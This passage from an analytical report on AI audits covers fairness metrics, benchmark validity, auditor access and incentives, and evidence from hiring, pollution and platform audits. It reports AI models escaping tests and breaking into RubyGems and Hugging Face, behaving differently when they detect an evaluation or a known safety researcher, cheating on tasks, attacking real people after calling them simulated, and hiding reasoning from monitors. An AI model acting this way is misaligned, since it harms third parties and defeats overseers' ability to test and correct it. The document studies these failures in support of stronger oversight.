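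The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received them (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). Soares reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models, allow independent external testing and monitor them after release. Asking questions falls far short of testing a model, and the Office may find it hard to test models often. Its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A Pour Demain report cited by Christoph recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

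The escaped agents will be a harder test of the law. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the breaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, but a spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

The Act exempts research, so it may not cover the incidents, which happened during testing. But the Commission told Soares that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks begins with the main pre-training run and lasts until the model is retired. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says there is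 no consensus on whether the Office's powers cover unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation whose main concepts include "placing on the market". If the Commission's reading is wrong, the Act could miss some of the models that an application audit misses, even though it has rules written for models.

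## Can an audit measure what matters?

The AI Office can order an examination of a model, but the result is useful only if the examiner can measure what people are worried about. Critics doubt that examiners can, because people disagree about what counts as a good result, a test may not measure what its name suggests, and auditors often see too little of the system. The auditors of COMPAS and pymetrics faced the same problems. LLMs add another, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

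### Two definitions of fairness

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B are qualified. A hiring tool built on an LLM shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
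| Selection rate | 52% | 31% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 92% | 77% |

The tool is fair by one common definition, because equally qualified people have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to, but unfair by another, because the groups have different selection rates. The impact ratio is 0.60, far below the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

The vendor could equalise the selection rates by shortlisting 21 more people from group B. But only six qualified people in that group have not already been shortlisted, so at least 15 of the 21 would be unqualified. The tool would then shortlist at least 31% of the unqualified applicants in group B (22 of 70), compared with 10% of those in group A, so it would no longer meet the first definition.

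No amount of engineering removes this conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people the tool shortlists, and f the share of unqualified people it shortlists. The selection rate is

s = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If t and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is

s_A − s_B = (p_A − p_B) × (t − f)

In this example the gap is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. It disappears only if the two groups have the same share of qualified people, or if t equals f, which would make the tool no better than choosing at random. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same sort of conflict, between equal error rates and a score that means the same thing for everyone.

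An audit can at least reveal the employer's choice of definition. The employer would make that choice even without an audit, perhaps without noticing. The audit report can include all four rows of the table and record which definition the employer adopted and who approved it, so that an applicant, a court or a regulator has something specific to dispute.

This reply holds only if the label "qualified" is accurate. If the employer based that label on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated people in group B, then more than 30 applicants in that group are qualified and the tool only looks even-handed. The impact ratio doesn't depend on the label, which is a good reason to report both measures.

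A general model involves many more choices of this kind, such as how many borderline requests it should refuse. Any "harmlessness" score depends on someone's view of where to draw that line, and a model auditor with no particular employer, country or law in mind has little basis for choosing one view over another.

### What a benchmark score means

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM benchmarks. They divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that represents it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether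 the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

Each step can introduce error. A model may reason soundly but fail a GSM8K problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. It may also succeed because similar problems were in its training data. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that this has happened. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more concerned about its use as a test of logical reasoning in general.

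To find out how common such weaknesses are, they began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search and a first screening by an LLM reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| The definition was contested, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
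| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| The paper compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The paper used statistical tests or gave a margin of error | 16.0% |
| The paper offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition of what they measured (0.782 × 0.522, from the first two rows). Contested definitions were common in benchmarks of alignment, which covers qualities such as harmlessness. These are often the qualities a regulator most wants an audit to establish.

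The lack of statistics can also mislead buyers. Suppose one model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 83%. The test that hiring auditors use to compare two rates gives z ≈ 1.2, so the difference could easily be chance. A buyer who sees only the scores would probably think the second model is better.

Some researchers chose questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

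The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out many tests that companies built for themselves. Experts who reviewed the same paper agreed moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the reviewers found some weakness in nearly every paper, and using stricter or more lenient reviewers would be unlikely to change that.

By this standard, OpenAI's A/B test was a poor guide to whether the sycophantic GPT-4o was good for users. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test comes close to measuring what it is meant to measure, because a model either takes over the simulated network or doesn't. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a finding that a model is "safe" or "aligned" than to a finding that it can do a particular thing. An auditor can often avoid the problem by claiming only that a model can do the specific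 thing tested.

Auditors can also check a test against what happens later, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT, if they have access to real conversations.

### When a model recognises a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an evaluation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the US level within a few months.

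The 96% figure describes what the model considered, but doesn't show that this changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to measure whether it did. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far the readings connect test awareness to something the model chose to do. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

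A calculation with invented numbers shows why it isn't enough for an auditor to know that a model suspects a test in 96% of audit cases. Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. The auditor will see misbehaviour in about 1.4% of cases (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in about 9.6% of them, seven times the audit's rate. If it suspects a test in 90% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 1.9% of them, which is close to the audit's rate. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, the audit is accurate however often the model suspects a test.

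Even a large audit may contain little evidence about how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If a model showed signs of suspicion in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 cases would remain. If the auditor saw no misbehaviour in those 40, they could use the rule of three to rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 7%.

Direct experiments have produced mixed results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour," Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without that sentence. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws it could exploit, so its good behaviour in obvious traps may not carry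 over to ordinary tasks. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results the opposite way from an incorrect one. The two experiments may be compatible, because peralice's sentence also revealed what the benchmark measured.

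Test awareness therefore makes an audit's results less certain, but not always too favourable, and it is no reason to dismiss bad behaviour. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

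### When a model recognises the auditor

A model may also adapt to the person using it, and some products already put the user's email address into the text the model reads. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published a study of this adaptation, *user awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. The researchers invented or collected details for 280 users, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude models the same tasks under each identity.

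The average effects were small. Claude's stated confidence was lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, by 1.4 percentage points for acting as it had just said it would and by 1.5 points for solving hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. On average, it did not refuse borderline requests less often. The differences in confidence and grading are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but they are small enough that they would rarely change an auditor's conclusion.

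The effects were larger for a few people, most of them safety researchers. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, as the user, the first kind of confidence fell by 5.0 points and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Stated confidence was lower for Askell in 22 of the models, and statistically significantly lower in 16.

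Most of these measurements record what a model reported about itself, which is weaker evidence of what it would do. The researchers also found nothing obviously harmful in the situations they tested. Given their results, an auditor who logs in with a work address from a well-known safety organisation could still take the easy precaution of repeating the tests from an ordinary account and reporting any difference.

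Reading the model's reasoning would probably not have revealed the effect. In the main Claude experiments, the models mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. Across the families, newer models mostly mentioned it less than older ones, though their behaviour still changed. Other evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. According to ifeng, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes.

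Auditors disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking" (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Real conversations show how a model behaves in ordinary use, but an auditor can't wait for a real attack on a power grid to learn whether the model would help. Staged tests are the only option for such dangers, and the auditor has to report how convincing the staging was.

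### What an auditor can see

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the first full case for giving auditors deeper access to models in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They distinguished between querying a model, examining its inner workings, and having information from outside the model, such as how the developer trained it.

An auditor who sees only outputs can prove that a failure exists, estimate how often it occurs with a given kind of prompt, and compare two versions of a model. That was enough for *Gender Shades*. Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. Some of Betley and colleagues' models, for example, misbehaved only when the prompt contained a secret trigger. If such a trigger is one word from a list of 50,000, the auditor can try them all, but if it is two words in order, there are 2.5 billion possibilities.

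An auditor who has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a dangerous answer more likely, and use this to guide the search for failures. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy to find out whether the model can do what it refuses to do, or read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic did for its 43% figure. Such readings need construct validity too, because someone has to show that a pattern inside the network represents suspicion of being tested. The weights also don't show which failed tests the company left out of its report.

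An auditor needs documents and access to the developer's staff. Documents can show what data the developer used, the results of its own tests and who approved a release, but they can also overwhelm an auditor. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Some warnings, such as the OpenAI testers' doubts about GPT-4o, never appear in a test score.

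*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside evaluators have tested models through an interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. METR (2026) reports that for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 it received ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. Anthropic supplied the scores and the answers, and METR ran only a few tests itself. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

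Two recent projects went further. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

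Charnock and colleagues propose making such visits continuous and giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work. They would let the developer remove sensitive details, but not unfavourable findings, from the published report, and would have the evaluator state whether a removal affects the conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this kind of access. Developers can still decide whom to admit. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not bypassed the institute before.

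### How long a result lasts

Even an auditor with perfect access can assess only one version of a model at one time. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that pre-release evaluations capture "only a single moment in a system's life". OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, roughly one every two months. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels takes at least several months, so the model could change before the auditor finished.

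METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how quickly an audit's findings can become outdated. METR recorded its observations on 23 September 2026, using a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report, and published them on 9 November. By then it had published a broader assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment for its wider view.

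A new prompt or tool can invalidate an audit result just as easily as a change to the model itself. People may also start using the product for something new. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release can find some kinds of failure but can't fully anticipate behaviour in complex social settings.

Some audit findings stay true longer than others. The result of a test on published open weights remains true of those weights. A finding that a company lets its sales team overrule its safety team may still hold after several new models, while a measured rate of bad replies may be out of date after one update. An audit report can allow for this by listing the exact version, prompt, filters and tools tested, and stating which changes would require new tests. Rerunning a fixed set of tests after each update takes much less work than a new audit, but the developer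 may gradually train the model to do well on that set.

### What auditors can verify today

| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| This version can do a particular dangerous thing | High | One well-documented success proves it |
| This hiring tool selected two groups at different rates | High, with complete records | Anyone can repeat the calculation |
| A known, fairly common failure occurs at about this rate | Moderate | OpenAI's forecasts were usually fairly close, but one was badly wrong |
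| The company follows its own safety procedures | Low to moderate | Outsiders have made only short visits with narrow access |
| The model behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Low | Experiments disagree about the size and direction of the effect |
| The model has no rare or hidden dangerous behaviour | Very low | Nobody can try every prompt, and updates restart the search |

These ratings assume a competent auditor and a cooperative developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers some support for the last two claims, from a company with every kind of access. It lists as limitations that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that some harmful behaviour may be harder to find than the company expects.

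An auditor of a hiring tool could therefore report today that a named version shortlisted one group at 0.91 times the rate of another on 2,000 real applications from a given month. An auditor of ChatGPT could report that, under the test conditions, a named version gave a certain kind of bad reply about four times in 100,000, with a margin of error, but neither auditor could honestly certify that the product is safe.

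## Do audits change what companies do, or only reassure?

An auditor may measure the right thing and report it accurately without changing what the company does. The report could even do harm if buyers and regulators read it and stop looking for problems themselves. To tell whether audits change behaviour, researchers need to know what companies would have done without them. The best evidence of this kind comes from factories in India, and the evidence from AI is more limited.

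### The companies named in Gender Shades

Gender Shades had found that products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ often got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) retested the three companies' products on the same portraits in August 2018, and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out.

| | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, everyone |
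|---|---|---|
| Three audited companies, first audit | 20.8% to 34.7% | 6.3% to 12.1% |
| Fall by August 2018 | 17.7 to 30.4 points | 5.7 to 8.3 points |
| Amazon, not audited at first | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos, not audited at first | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited, still had error rates in the same range as the audited companies' original ones. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that the whole industry was fixing the problem anyway.

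But Buolamwini and Raji report error rates for Amazon and Kairos at only one point in time, so the figures don't show whether those two were also improving. They may simply have had weaker products. The comparison covers five companies, and Buolamwini also worked on the original audit. The audited companies knew what kind of photograph the researchers had used, so they may have improved less on other faces than on these portraits.

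The companies also had a commercial reason to act, because a more accurate product is easier to sell. An auditor who told OpenAI to make ChatGPT less flattering would be asking for a change that some users might dislike. Gender Shades doesn't show how companies respond to findings that call for that sort of change.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking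 all the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of 473 factories, run with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. About half the factories stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the measurements by repeating them on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

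| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between auditors and back-checks in the share of all readings that met the limit | 29 points | 5 points |
| Readings that met the limit in a survey about six months later | 57% | 60% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit, which made a factory look legal but not suspiciously clean.

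The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed one. So more honest firms joining the reformed system can't explain the change.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research centre to which Duflo and her co-authors belong, puts the fall at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were real.

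The share of readings that met the limit hardly rose, and chance could explain the difference (last row of the table). The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, seemingly because they were the most likely to be penalized if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's power and water in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was just over the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

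Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. In 2015 Gujarat adopted the reforms across the state, and software now assigns auditors at random.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer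 could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

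These figures don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law, because some don't use such tools and some send the notice only after a person applies. The law also leaves each employer to decide whether it is covered. If managers give a tool's score no more weight than any other factor, the tool falls outside the rules, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them needs an audit. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

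The published audits looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told the same researchers in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also found that one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, but they could not establish why.

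Selective posting can make the pass rate look higher than it is. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of the tools pass. If half of the employers with a passing tool post the report, and only two of the other 60 do, the public sees 22 reports, 20 of them for tools that passed. The pass rate appears to be 91% when it is 40%.

An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to hide it. The fine for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, so *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more.

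The law did change at least one company's behaviour. It told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply, though it still uses them elsewhere. Whether this helped applicants depends on how fairly the company's recruiters treat them, which no audit under the law would measure.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026),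 a guide for employers. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*), so enforcement may improve.

### Large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a conclusion on each of the company's duties, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The company then has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

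In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors gave several platforms a negative overall opinion. Auditors will therefore sometimes report that a company has broken the rules even when that company chose and paid them. Platforms must publish the reports, so they can't withhold a bad one, as some employers in New York did.

It is harder to say what the platforms changed because of the audits. All of them had to be audited, so there are no similar unaudited platforms to compare them with. The European Commission can also investigate a platform directly. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly because the platform's blue check marks misled users. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the fine is not evidence that the audits work.

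### Why an audit may change nothing

The auditor's income can depend on pleasing the company. Let q be the extra chance of losing the client after a candid report, V the value of that client's future fees, d the chance that somebody discovers a false report, and L what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report if

q × V > d × L

Suppose an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, the client's future fees are worth $500,000, and exposure for softening a report would cost the auditor $5 million. With a 1% chance of discovery, softening the report saves an expected $200,000 and costs an expected $50,000. With a 20% chance, the expected cost rises to $1 million. Random assignment and central payment reduce the risk of losing the client over an honest report, because the factory can no longer dismiss its auditor,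 and back-checks raise the chance of discovery. In Gujarat, the threat of losing a licence had little effect when hardly anyone was checking.

Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for audits of AI developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited, and standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also recommend a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that a 2002 law created to oversee US accounting firms.

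Even an honest auditor may have too narrow a task. Local Law 144 requires audits to test for bias by race and sex, so an audit that follows it would miss the bias against older applicants that Bone and colleagues found in ten LLMs. The city's rules also let employers leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers left out 20% of the ratios in the published reports for this reason, many of them for Indigenous applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also exclude some periods from the data if they disclose this.

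The auditor's findings may have no consequences either. Gujarat's regulator could shut a factory down, and factories responded most where a shutdown was likely. New York's law relies on job applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with bad results, but the students had trouble finding the reports. None of the reports they found explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

A clean report may also make other people less careful. Suppose an employer's own checks catch 50% of faults and an audit independently catches 40%. Together they would catch 70%. If the employer drops its own checks after the audit, only 40% are caught, which is worse than having no audit.

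The evidence for this last danger is weaker than for the others. Sarah Bana's remark that buyers take audits at face value was an expert's impression rather than a measurement. In Gujarat, nobody seems to have been reassured. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the old audits were unreliable, and officials' review of them was mostly a formality.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

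On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that work on preventing risks needs time to catch up with the models' abilities. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies to verify a slowdown. Anthropic would give them permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026).

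Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Under his proposal, evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish what they find.

This would help with the problem of narrow scope. An evaluator who is there all year could examine a model that Anthropic uses only internally, or notice that staff have doubts about a release. Maurice Chiodo, an AI auditor, told Krywko that an audit team also needs people whose expertise matches each role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand.

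Chiodo worries more about independence. Evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks may come to see the staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat trial can't settle whether Chiodo and Edwards are right, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. But it shows that the same auditors can behave very differently when their incentives change. An outside body could choose the evaluators, pay them and move them to another company every year or two.

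The redaction terms are also disputed. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since publishing exact instructions for getting past a safeguard could help criminals. Edwards makes the more careful objection that decisions about what to remove will be political and commercial. A finding that a safeguard is weak is both unfavourable and security-sensitive, so Anthropic could have a permitted reason to remove the findings that matter most.

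Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial solution. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full version. If the regulator saw both versions, it could challenge redactions that hid more than necessary.

At least one outside reviewer has already criticised Anthropic after receiving confidential material from the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Depending on a company's goodwill for access therefore doesn't always stop reviewers from criticising it. However, the review did not establish that the risk was high.

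Anthropic can still choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside the company's voluntary steps, and a law could take both decisions away from the company. Six AI companies' promise to the White House has a similar weakness, because each will hire its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

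### Which designs would carry over to LLMs

| Design feature | Evidence that it works | Use for LLM audits |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody else chooses and pays the auditor | Strong, but only as part of the Gujarat package | Central payment is easy to copy; random choice needs a pool of qualified auditors |
| A second team repeats some of the tests | Strong, with the same limit | Good for specific tests of a named version; poor for a general verdict on safety |
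| A regulator penalises bad results | Moderate; the largest cuts came where penalties were likeliest | Possible if the law gives somebody the power |
| Compulsory publication with the company's name | Moderate, from Gender Shades; weak where companies decide whether to publish | Best for results that outsiders can check |
| Permanent evaluators inside the company | Almost none yet | Worth testing, with outside control of who they are |

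Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, or last longer than the two years they studied. For example, the people doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. But they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits, and in all the markets they knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly.

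Pollution is easier to measure against a standard than an LLM's behavior, because the law sets a limit for each pollutant and two teams can measure it with the same instruments. No such limit exists for sycophancy. But an LLM audit is easier to repeat. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor and a back-checker may get different readings even if both are honest. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, with its prompt and filters, and a second team can run the same tests on it months later.

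Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms to choose from in each year of the trial, while few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. An auditor who must learn how a complicated company works may also need to stay for several years. Duflo and colleagues think longer assignments may be better for financial auditors for this reason.

The hiring tools covered by Local Law 144 are a much closer match, whether or not they use an LLM. There are many employers, and anyone with the records can repeat the calculation. New York could assign auditors at random to half of the employers, pay those auditors from a common fund, recheck a sample of their work and compare the results with those from the other half. There are too few leading AI developers for an equally informative trial. If researchers randomly chose three of six companies for better audits, those three would have a one in 20 chance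 of ending up with the three best safety records even if the audits did nothing.

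## What do audits cost, and could other rules do the job better?

Random assignment, central payment and second checks make audits more honest, but also more expensive. In May and June 2026, AI companies and industry groups disagreed about whether audits of LLM developers are worth the expense, in a debate over SB 315, an Illinois bill that requires the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the governor to veto it, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, criticised the audits in particular.

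### Expense, delay and small firms

*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that Jeremy Kudon, who runs the network, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. In its letter to the governor, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos, 2026), NetChoice argues that spending on compliance leaves developers with less money for research, including safety research. Neither the letter nor Kudon's reported comments include an estimate of the cost.

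An audit is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten auditors work for six months and each costs $400,000 a year, so the audit costs $2 million. That is 40% of a year's revenue for a startup that takes in $5 million, but 0.4% for a company that takes in $500 million.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue threshold exempts small startups. By the formula given earlier, a model with a trillion parameters crosses the computing threshold after about 17 trillion tokens of training.

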